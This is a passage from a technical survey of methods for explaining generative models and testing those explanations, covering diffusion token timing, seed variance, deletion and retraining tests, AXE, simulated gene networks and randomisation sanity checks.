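where a rises from near 0 at the start of generation to near 1 at the end. Keep this noisy value fixed and remove the word. A perfect network's estimate of the clean pixel then changes by 2(1 − a), and its estimate of the noise changes by 2√(a(1 − a)).

| Stage | a | Change in the estimated clean pixel | Change in the estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
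| Middle | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Late | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The word matters most at the start when the target is the clean pixel and in the middle when the target is the noise, even though both columns describe the same network and word. Near the end, the word has little effect on either target because the noisy pixel already shows whether there is snow. Similarly, in text, "York" is likely after "New" whatever the prompt is.

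The timing also depends on the kind of feature. Broad features such as layout vary more between images than fine texture does. If the pixel's variance were 100, the word's effect on the clean estimate would have fallen to 0.17 at a = 0.1, but with a variance of 0.01 it would be almost 2. This fits the common observation that early steps determine the composition and later ones fill in detail. A heatmap summed over all the steps doesn't show this difference in timing.

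Yadeta tracks each token's importance from step to step for prompts such as "a man drinking coffee" and surveys people about which stages most affected structure and texture. The survey records what people see in the images, which may differ from what the network computes. A more direct test would remove a word during only some of the steps, let the model finish with the full prompt and compare the final images. That comparison would include the effects of an early change on every later step.

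### Randomness between seeds

The seed is the number that determines a model's random draws. Two images from the same prompt but different seeds can differ greatly, so an analyst who removes a word from the prompt has to separate the effect of removing it from the effect of new noise.

Suppose removing a word lowers a similarity score by 0.05 on average, and scores for the same prompt vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. With n independent images for each version of the prompt, the standard error of the difference is

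√(0.10²/n + 0.10²/n)

With one image per version, the standard error is 0.14, nearly three times the effect. Using 32 images per version reduces it to 0.025, half the effect, but a test at the usual 5% level would still detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 63 images per version. For a ten-word prompt, removing each word in turn and comparing the results with the same set of originals takes 352 images at 32 per version, or 693 at 63 per version.

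Using the same seeds for both versions requires far fewer images. If the scores of images that share a seed have a correlation of 0.8, seven pairs give the same precision as 32 images per version with independent seeds. With a single fixed seed and no other source of randomness, the difference has no sampling error, but it explains only one draw. In this example the differences have a standard deviation of 0.06 between seeds, so removing the word could easily lower the score by 0.11 for one seed and raise it by 0.01 for another, and both results would be correct for their own images. To estimate the word's usual effect, an analyst should average over several shared seeds and report the spread.

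Measuring a word's effect by similarity to the original image requires a baseline, which is the original's average similarity to new images from the unchanged prompt. If that average is 0.80, and the average for images from the prompt without the word is 0.75, the word's effect is 0.05. Using the original's perfect similarity to itself as the baseline would give 0.25 and make every word look important.

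*Whose Values Are Generated?* measured how prompt refinement changes the values that images express. It compared 5,760 images made with refinement to 5,760 made without it, using matched prompts and seeds. On one scale, HiDream's refiner raised the score by 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.20. Intervals should be much wider in a study that removes single words from a handful of prompts.

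### Reading patterns from a model's samples

Traversal starts from one code at a time, but an analyst can instead draw many codes, generate a sample from each and look for patterns in the whole collection. This requires no access to the network's weights. Hess, Hackenberg and Binder did this for gene data in *Exploring generative deep learning for omics data using log-linear models* (2020). They divided the values of every gene and latent variable into high and low, counted how often each combination occurred and fitted a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of those counts as a sum of the variables' separate and joint effects.

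The method adds genes one at a time. At each step, it compares a model in which the candidate gene is unrelated to the latent variable and the genes already chosen with one that allows every joint effect. The measure of improvement is the fall in

G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E)

where O is an observed count and E is the count that the model expects. Suppose a gene is high in 400 of 500 samples with a high latent variable and in 100 of 500 samples with a low one. If the two were unrelated, all four expected counts would be 250, which gives a G² of about 385. An unrelated gene would usually give a value near 1. Once the list contains some genes, the method can also find a gene that matters only in combination with them.

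When the codes come from a VAE's prior, each latent variable is random and independent of the others. An association between a latent variable and a gene then measures the variable's average effect through the decoder, much as in a randomised experiment. In the earlier case of two genes that rise and fall together, both would show the association, whereas encoder attributions would miss the effect on the second gene because the encoder uses only gene A. This interpretation is weaker when the codes come from real cells, because their latent variables may be correlated.

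Hess and colleagues tested the method on 105 marker genes in 1,525 cells from the mouse cortex. They selected 12 genes from 10,000 samples of a VAE and another 12 from a deep Boltzmann machine, and the two lists shared eight genes. These included Pvalb, Sst and Vip, which distinguish three large groups of neurons. They also used these eight genes to label synthetic cells, giving each one the type of a real cell with the same pattern of high and low values. The labels formed clearer clusters than those based on any of 100 random sets of eight marker genes. The random sets were fairly easy to beat, because they could include markers of non-neural cells. The team had removed those cells before training, so their markers were only noise in this test.

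Treppner and colleagues repeated the labelling on blood cells. They trained scVI on 7,480 cells and 2,000 genes, extracted eight genes and used them to label cells sampled from the model. Judging from a plot, most labels agreed with the original cell types. They then did the same with a version of scVI that has a linear decoder and got eight different genes. Some genes on one list are closely related to genes on the other, such as S100A12 and S100A8, so the models may have learned similar patterns and the method may have picked different representatives. A biologist should therefore treat each listed gene as one member of a group and not assume that unlisted genes are unimportant.

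The method is also limited in practice because every added gene doubles the size of the table. With 12 genes and one latent variable, the table has 8,192 cells, so 10,000 samples average 1.2 per cell, and the last few genes are chosen using very little data. Splitting variables at the median also hides some relationships. A gene that is active only at middle values of a latent variable would be active equally often in the high and low halves, so it would seem unrelated to that variable.

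### Explaining with examples

PXGen, the method of Huang and colleagues, tests a model with example inputs called anchors. For a VAE, it computes two numbers for each anchor: the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, and the reconstruction error. It then generates images from the model, computes the same two numbers for them, and uses the highest value of each, averaged over several rounds, as the threshold.

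| | Low reconstruction error | High reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| **Low divergence** | Typical of what the model generates | "Model delusion" |
| **High divergence** | "Aligned conception" | Foreign to the model |

Huang and colleagues trained a VAE on 4,000 handwritten 0s and used about 54,000 images of other digits and 2,000 further 0s as anchors. The "model delusion" group contained the digits that the VAE reconstructed as 0s. The "aligned conception" group included images of the digit 1 that the VAE reconstructed well, although its training set had no 1s. Because each group can contain thousands of images, PXGen shows only a few, chosen either to differ from each other as much as possible or to represent clusters.

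The numbers do not fully support the names of the groups. Huang and colleagues treat a low divergence as a sign that the model recognises the input. But the divergence is zero when the encoder returns the prior, and the code then contains no information about the input, so the decoder would draw an arbitrary image of the digit 0. Some cases of "model delusion" may therefore be inputs that the encoder ignored.

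Huang and colleagues also used PXGen to find the most representative training images. They removed the images outside the typical group, retrained the VAE and compared its samples with the original model's. The two sets of samples were more similar than when they used VAE-TracIn to choose which images to remove. VAE-TracIn, which traces influence through the training process, also took at least a hundred times as long. This check is useful because it involves what the model generates, but it shows which training images are typical, not why the decoder draws a particular stroke.

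PXGen can show that a model handles a whole class of inputs badly, which the log-linear method's list of associated genes would not show. The log-linear method identifies the features that vary with a latent variable, whereas someone viewing PXGen's output has to guess them. PXGen also needs a latent code for each anchor, which is a problem for a GAN because it has no encoder to provide one. The log-linear method needs only the codes that the analyst sampled.

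### Building a decoder that people can read

Another option is to give up some accuracy and train a model with a decoder simple enough to read. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, replaced scVI's decoder network with a linear function and kept the nonlinear encoder. The expected activity of gene g is then based on

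Σⱼ w_gj zⱼ

so the weight w_gj states how strongly latent variable j raises or lowers gene g. The weight is the same for every cell, so one table of weights replaces all the traversals an analyst might run. No approximation is involved, because the weights are the decoder.

Svensson and colleagues trained the model on 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. One latent variable raised the expression of two genes important for early embryonic tissue, and another raised the expression of the genes for a component of haemoglobin. In Treppner and colleagues' study of blood cells, the weights linked one variable to marker genes for B cells and another to those for natural killer cells. For this kind of question, reading the weights is easier and less error-prone than using any of the post-hoc methods.

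A linear decoder fits the data worse. Every linear version that Svensson and colleagues tried had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary VAE, and Treppner and colleagues found that samples from the linear version separated the cell types slightly less well. A linear decoder also leaves the encoder unexplained, and its weights can be easy to read but wrong about the biology. Treppner and colleagues cite evidence that scVI often shows genes as active together when they are not, and they warn that the linear version may do the same.

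The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *siVAE*, an interpretable VAE with nonlinear decoders for single-cell data, performed better than the linear model. Part of its advantage may come from its different noise model, since a version with scVI's count distribution did worse.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies a similar approach to diffusion models. It builds the network from units whose combined effect on an image reduces to a single linear summary, from which each prompt token gets a share of relevance. If the network has no bias terms, the summary should reproduce the generated image, and in tests the two were very similar. In one failed example, the prompt asked for a shark but none appeared, and the token "shark" had a relevance of 0.18%. A user could treat such a low score as a signal to regenerate the image, although a small object drawn correctly might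 also have a low score. Like the linear decoder, this method requires training a new model, so it cannot explain one that is already in use.

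## Testing explanations by deleting inputs

An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. The most common check is to remove the highest-scoring features and see how far the target falls. If the scores are right, the target should fall steeply.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) described the usual form of this deletion test and a counterpart, the insertion test. Both rank the features from highest score to lowest. The deletion test replaces them with a baseline in that order, a few at a time, and records the target after each step. The insertion test starts with every feature set to the baseline and restores them in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the target plotted against the share of features changed. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

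The two tests catch different mistakes. As an example, we can use the prompt that states the same fact in each of two sentences, and add a third sentence that has no effect. We rescale the answer's log-probability so that it is 1 if the prompt contains at least one copy of the fact and 0 if it contains none.

| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
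| Both copies, then the irrelevant sentence | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| One copy, the irrelevant sentence, the other copy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The irrelevant sentence, then both copies | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Restoring one copy is enough to bring back the answer, so the insertion test cannot show whether the other copy also ranks highly. The deletion test can show this, but it does not distinguish the two worse rankings.

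### Measuring the shift in a representation

An encoder has no class score to track. For a model that judges how alike two images are, *Why do These Match?* (2019) used the similarity score instead and deleted parts of one image. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked the code itself. They replaced the highest-ranked features with a baseline x̄ and measured the latent shift, the distance between the codes before and after:

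‖f(x) − f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̄)‖

Here m is 0 for each replaced feature and 1 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. If the ranking is good, the shift should rise quickly.

They ran the test on three models. The recurrent autoencoder, which reads a heartbeat one time step at a time, learned from 2,919 normal heartbeats, and the test used only abnormal ones.

| Model | Data | Numbers in the code | Baseline |
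|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | MNIST, handwritten digits | 4 | Black image |
| Recurrent autoencoder | ECG5000, heartbeats of 140 time steps | 64 | Average normal heartbeat |
| SimCLR, a contrastive encoder | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 512 | Blurred copy of the image |

On all three, masking the features chosen by any of the attribution methods shifted the code significantly further than masking random ones, and Integrated Gradients did best. The shift rose steeply over the first few features and then more slowly, as expected if the most influential features are masked first.

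These results show that the scores contain information about which features change the code, but that information need not come from the encoder. About four-fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. Most of a random mask's replacements therefore have no effect, and ranking pixels by brightness would probably beat it. Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, the amount by which the test will change that feature, so it ranks black pixels as irrelevant, which a plain gradient does not do. Ranking features by the size of xᵢ − x̄ᵢ alone would show how much of Integrated Gradients' success comes from this factor.

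The test also measures something close to what the label-free methods explain. If x′ is the masked input, then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(x′)‖² − 2⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩

The first term is constant and the last contains the label-free target. A method that correctly finds the features supporting that target will therefore tend to find features that increase the shift. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the same baselines for the attribution methods and the test. Their experiment is a good check that the methods work as intended, but weaker evidence that the inner product is the right target to explain.

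The latent shift also depends on the scale of the latent axes. In the two-input example, stretching one axis tenfold changed which input moved the code further. Dividing each latent variable by its standard deviation over the data would undo that stretch. An analyst with a decoder could instead measure the distance between the two reconstructions, which does not depend on the latent axes, but this would test the encoder and decoder together.

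### Baselines and built-in advantages

The choice of baseline affects every deletion test. Petsiuk and colleagues started their insertion test from a blurred image, because an oval region restored to a plain canvas might have made the classifier detect a balloon. For their deletion test they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) found that changing the baseline altered the scores enough to make it hard to compare attribution methods reliably.

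Some methods also have an advantage because they resemble the test. RISE, introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, scores a pixel by the average class probability over random masks that leave the pixel visible. They therefore used masking both to produce explanations and to grade them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests including, as an upper reference point, a ranking found by searching directly for the best test score. A simple version repeatedly removes whichever remaining group of features lowers the target most. This takes 210 evaluations with 20 groups, and comparing a method's score with the result shows how much the method could still improve.

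A method can also score well by finding weaknesses in the network. In deletion tests on two image classifiers, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that Integrated Gradients lowered the class score fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause large errors. LRP and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, did not produce such inputs. The same effect may have helped Integrated Gradients in the latent-shift tests.

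### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall just because the inputs are unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs still contained most of the useful information, so about five-sixths of the original fall came from the first classifier's unfamiliarity with them.

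Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new network at each level of deletion. They tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst possible ranking, which made that ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy under the same ranking held until 75% of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones were left to remove.

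Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking on photographs. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, where accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, starting with those Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

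Integrated Gradients did best in the latent-shift tests but badly in these retraining tests on classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also retrained the MNIST autoencoder. Removing the highest-ranked pixels increased the retrained autoencoder's error more than removing random ones did. This is reassuring, although random deletion is again a weak comparison when most pixels are black.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result describes a series of new models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. For the encoder that uses gene A and ignores the matching gene B, an accurate attribution ranks A first, but after A is deleted, a new encoder can learn to use B and do equally well. ROAR would then count the accurate attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy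 may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. A retrained encoder may also use different latent axes, so the analyst can compare the two models' losses but cannot directly measure the distance between their codes.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of deletion on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 networks in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for a smaller comparison and used CIFAR-10 because that many runs would have been impractical on ImageNet. Few researchers could retrain a large language model or diffusion model even once.

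### Filling the gaps

Retraining can also let a network learn from the shape of the deleted region. If a task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right, a good attribution deletes pixels on the object's side. A retrained classifier can then find the answer from the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

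I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask marking the deleted pixels, and x′ is the image with the gaps filled. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the image.

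Rong and colleagues therefore made the mask hard to see by filling each gap with a weighted average of nearby pixels plus some noise. The ranking of the methods then depended much less on whether the most or the least important pixels were deleted first. With this filling, skipping retraining also made little difference, and it saved up to 99% of the computation.

Filling gaps is harder in other kinds of data. Genes don't have neighbours the way pixels do, so an analyst would have to predict a deleted gene from correlated ones. If the prediction restores gene A from gene B, deleting A has no effect and the test again penalises an accurate attribution. Using the generative model under test to fill the gaps adds that model's errors, as it does with LIME. More realistic filling does not make the test neutral either. Ademi and colleagues found that attribution methods tended to do best when the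 test replaced pixels the same way they did.

Models with random outputs also require repeated sampling. A test with 20 steps needs outputs for 21 versions of the input. At 32 images per version, as in the earlier example of variation between seeds, one test takes 672 images. In that example, using the same seven seeds for every version would reduce the total to 147.

### Testing explanations of long answers

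With a language model, an analyst can avoid repeated sampling by generating the answer once and then measuring how probable it remains as the input changes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) used this approach in *Tracing the Evidence* to test explanations of vision-language models that reason in text about an image. They gave the model an image and a question and generated up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answer, always taking the most probable next token. They then kept this text fixed and changed only the input.

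They ranked the image and question tokens by attribution score and divided them into 20 groups. They deleted image tokens by blurring the matching parts of the picture and rerunning the image encoder, and question tokens by replacing them with padding tokens. At each step they recorded F, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which is the exponential of the mean log-probability target described earlier. They rescaled the curve of F to run from 1 for the original input to 0 for the fully altered one. Each test requires 21 passes through the model and doesn't generate any new text.

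Their own method, VTRACE, adds up influence over every path from an input token to the response. Suppose an image patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly. It also contributes 0.5 to a reasoning token, which contributes 0.6 to the answer. The patch then scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the matrix W holds all the direct contributions, then the sums over all paths are

W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

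where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because each token can influence only later ones. VTRACE then rescales the image scores relative to the text scores, using the falls in the response's log-probability when it masks the image, the question or both.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions, using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives averages over the six sets for VTRACE and four of the others. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and FlashTrace follows influence back through a limited number of reasoning steps.

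| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Image and question: insertion | Image and question: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE led on all six sets, and also when the model's answer was wrong. On three other models it won nearly every comparison.

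The comparison does not include a random ranking, but one should get about the same area on both tests, because deleting a random 30% of the input leaves the same kind of input as restoring a random 70%. ReAGent's two areas differ by only about 0.05, so it may be little better than random. VTRACE's differ by 0.30 for images alone and 0.43 for images and questions together. ReAGent perturbs the input, as the tests do, so resembling the test does not guarantee a good score.

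VTRACE's rescaling step uses much the same quantity as the test, which could give it an unfair advantage, but the advantage appears to be small. In a separate comparison, removing rescaling lowered its insertion area for images and questions only from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect paths lowered it to 0.470. VTRACE also led on image tokens, whose order rescaling cannot change.

Other features of the protocol make the areas harder to interpret. Rescaling every curve to run from 1 to 0 hides how much the input mattered. The curve could look the same whether blurring the whole image lowered F from 0.80 to 0.78 or from 0.80 to 0.10. Yuan and colleagues also stop a deletion curve from rising again by keeping the lowest value so far. A curve of 1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0 becomes 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and its area falls from 0.47 to 0.30. A sudden drop therefore lowers a ranking's area even if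 the curve would otherwise have recovered as more of the input was deleted. Fixing the response also hides some of the image's influence, as it does in Kang and colleagues' method.

The area also depends only on the order of the scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore report a second measure, MAS, which adds a penalty when the share of attribution removed differs from the share of the response lost. For the target 4x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (2, 1), deleting x₁ leaves 20% of the target. Scores of 8 and 2 leave 20% of the attribution and incur no penalty, while scores of 6 and 4 leave 40% and add 0.2 to the curve at that step. When the test covered both images and questions, VTRACE's advantage was larger on MAS, where its deletion score was 29.6% lower than the best alternative's, than on the ordinary measure, where it was 18.0% lower.

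### Evaluation using only real data

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a test should not alter inputs at all. They propose three principles: the standard for a good explanation should be able to change with the data point, it should be able to change with the model, and the score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

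One objection is that many perturbation tests favour a particular method by design. For example, a test might add noise to an input, use the attribution scores to predict the new outputs linearly, and measure the error. The scores with the smallest error are the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the noisy copies. With squared error and Gaussian noise, these scores are a form of LIME. They approach the gradient as the noise shrinks, and they become SHAP values if the copies are sampled differently. The choice of test therefore largely determines which method scores best. The proof does not apply directly to deletion tests, which use a ranking instead of a linear prediction, but these tests also have a best ranking, which a search could try to find.

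An alternative, AXE, measures whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each data point, it takes the n features with the largest scores and finds the k real data points most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output from the model's outputs for those neighbours. The final score is the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on Slack and colleagues' attack, which hides a model's reliance on race or sex from LIME and SHAP. They constructed explanations that named either the feature the model really used or a harmless one, and checked which scored higher. AXE preferred the correct explanation for all ten attacked models. They also tested two perturbation measures, which track how much the output changes when features are changed. The one that changes the important features failed on three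 models, and the one that changes the unimportant features failed on seven. On one lending model, the first measure scored the correct explanation 0.032 and the incorrect one 0.148, while AXE scored them 1.00 and 0.68. In a separate comparison, both perturbation measures ranked random explanations particularly well.

This is strong evidence that perturbation tests can fail in the same way as the explanations they are used to evaluate. But AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, and a feature can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. In the example of genes A and B, an explanation that names only B scores as well as one that names only A. A deletion test that sets genes to zero would correctly give the explanation naming A a better score. AXE also doesn't use the signs of the explanation's scores, so reversing every sign would not change the result.

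Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for tabular data and models with yes-or-no outputs. An analyst could adapt it to a VAE's encoder by predicting a latent variable from cells with similar values of the top-ranked genes, then measuring the share of the variable's variance that the predictions explain. Stretching that variable's axis would not affect the result, but rotating the latent axes would. AXE would be harder to apply to long prompts, because a dataset may contain no other prompt with the same important words, and so no close neighbours to predict from.

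## Testing explanations against known mechanisms and random controls

Deletion tests compare an explanation with the model's response to altered inputs. They don't show whether the explanation matches the process that produced the data, because nobody fully knows that process for real cells or photographs. With a simulator, the analyst writes the rules that generate the data and can check the explanation against them.

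But a model trained on simulated data may not have learned the simulator's rules. Suppose the simulator makes gene A activate gene B, and an explanation of the model's value for B gives A a score of zero. The explanation may be wrong, or the model may predict B from a third gene that rises and falls with B, in which case zero is the correct score. Comparing the explanation with the simulator's rules can't distinguish these two cases.

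An analyst can rule out a badly trained model by writing the decoder by hand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, did this with a dataset called Sinelines, where each example is a curve of 64 points:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The generative model is itself a formula, with five latent variables: slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. Any error in an explanation of it must therefore come from the explanation. The formula was built for a user study, but it would suit tests of attribution methods equally well. Its weakness is that a short formula lacks the irregularities of a trained network.

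With a trained model, the analyst has to check what the model learned before grading the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol for doing this with text classifiers. The analyst plants a word that gives away the label, confirms that the model relies on it, and only then checks whether the explanation ranks the word highly.

Simulators also allow interventions, which can resolve the ambiguity of latent axes. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves a theorem for the case where the simulator holds one true variable fixed while the others vary, and the autoencoder must keep one of its latent variables constant on those data. Under the theorem's assumptions, every latent variable is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. The constrained latent variable can stay constant only if its weights on all the varying true variables are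 zero, so it must be a shifted and rescaled copy of the fixed one. Real datasets rarely include interventions that hold one variable exactly fixed while the others vary.

### Simulated cells with a known gene network

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested LRP on simulated cells, in the same study that explained cell-type predictions. Their simulator has 128 genes, each with ten randomly chosen regulators. Every link has a random sign and a strength between 1 and 3. A cell's state x changes according to

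dx = (Ax + b + γ) dt + σ dw

where A contains the network's links, b sets the baseline activity, dw is random noise and γ is a perturbation that pushes one gene up or down. The simulator then draws gene counts from the cell's state.

This equation gives two correct answers for each perturbation. The direct effects are Aγ. The total effects, once the cell has settled, are −A⁻¹γ, and these include effects that pass through other genes. For example, suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 with strength 2, gene 2 represses gene 3 with strength 1, and all three decay at a rate of 1. A perturbation that raises gene 1 by one unit eventually raises gene 2 by 2 and lowers gene 3 by 2. Gene 3 changes as much as gene 2, even though gene 1 doesn't act on gene 3 directly.

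The team first trained scGPT, a transformer for single-cell data, on simulated unperturbed cells from a set of 8 million. They hid a quarter, a half or three-quarters of each cell's genes and trained the model to fill in the missing values, a task that requires no labels. They then attached a second network and fine-tuned the combined model to predict how cells respond to perturbations, using another 5 million unperturbed cells and 1 million perturbed ones.

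They computed two kinds of LRP score for each predicted gene. Gene relevance traces the prediction back to the perturbed gene's activity in the unperturbed input cell. Perturbation relevance traces it back to a separate input that identifies the perturbation. As a control, they rewired the network 999 times, keeping the number of links into and out of each gene the same, and graded the same scores against every rewired version. The p-value was

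p = (1 + number of rewired networks that match the scores at least as well) / 1000

Gene relevance recovered the direct links only modestly, but it did better than chance. None of the 999 control networks matched the scores as well as the real network did (p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 networks). Gene relevance recovered neither total effects nor whether links were activating or repressing. Perturbation relevance did about as well as the model's own predicted changes in gene activity, and slightly better on total effects. The changes observed in the simulated cells matched the network much better than either.

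Most of the mismatch probably came from the model rather than LRP. The data contained far more information about the network than the model's predictions did. Across all genes, the model's error was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from predicting the same average perturbed cell every time, though the model distinguished perturbations well. LRP seems to have described the model fairly well. When the team removed the perturbation input, the sizes of the resulting changes had a rank correlation of 0.81 with perturbation relevance. Masking the perturbed gene in the input cell, which does not involve LRP, revealed little more of the network than gene relevance did. Gene relevance also measures the contribution of a gene's activity before the perturbation, so there was no strong reason to expect it to match the perturbation's total effect.

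The team developed the analysis on one network, finalized the protocol, and only then tried the analysis on a second network with half the links rewired. The results were similar, so the team is unlikely to have tuned the analysis to the first network.

Biologists never have the complete network, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested the scores with sparse knowledge of it. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that responded most strongly and revealed only which of them were direct targets. They then counted how many of those targets were among the 20 highest-scoring genes. All the scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets and scores swapped between perturbations, but none did significantly better against the real network than against the rewired ones. High scores went to genes that respond strongly, whether they were direct targets or further down the chain, like genes 2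 and 3 in the example. Without the comparison to rewired networks, the scores would have appeared to reveal regulatory links.

LRP was more useful for diagnosing the model. After five epochs of training, the LRP scores already recovered more known targets than those from untrained models, but the predicted changes in gene activity did not. The share of relevance assigned to the perturbation input had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the model predicted each perturbation, or 0.67 after controlling for simple properties of the output. Measuring this share requires no knowledge of the network.

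The study provides only indirect evidence about unsupervised latent variables. It explained the predicted activities of named genes, which have a clear meaning, and its fine-tuning data identified every perturbation. It shows that LRP can trace a prediction back through an encoder trained by reconstruction, but it doesn't test whether LRP can explain one of that encoder's unlabelled coordinates. Testing that would require adding a known factor to the data, finding the coordinates that represent it, and explaining those. The rewired networks are the most transferable part of the design, because they preserve the features of the correct answer that could make an uninformative explanation look accurate.

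### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model learned should change if the learning is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network.

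Plain gradients changed as they should when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for random weights as for trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately, but anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed this change because the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

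The test became a common way of ranking methods, but *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that this use is unsound. Two maps of pure noise are uncorrelated, so a method that ignores the model and returns noise gets an excellent score. Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it, and a faithful explanation should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more of the model. In one image classifier, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals. Several of the researchers helped develop LRP, which does badly when the test is used for ranking, but the argument about noise holds regardless. The test can detect a method that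 ignores the model's weights, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

For a VAE, the equivalent test is to randomise the encoder when explaining inference and the decoder when explaining generation. It is better to compare label-free scores and check whether a trained model's scores resemble those of retrained copies more than those of randomised ones. Comparing "latent variable 3" before and after randomisation would be uninformative, because its meaning can also change between two properly trained models.

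An analyst could shuffle each gene's values separately among the cells, since there are no labels to shuffle. Every gene would keep its own distribution, but all relationships between genes would disappear. If explanations of a VAE trained on the shuffled data still produced convincing gene programmes, those programmes would have to come from individual genes' activity levels or from the biologist seeing patterns that aren't there.

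Researchers have randomised generative language models, with conflicting results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of them active at once. A language model describes each feature, and the score measures how well the description identifies the text that activates it. On Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from models with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained models. The score missed that features in random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

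*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a transformer's raw dimensions, and the random control worked well for this method. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in untrained Mistral 7B. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different methods and models. Researchers need to run the control for each method, since results from one don't carry over to another.

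### Attribution to conspicuous features

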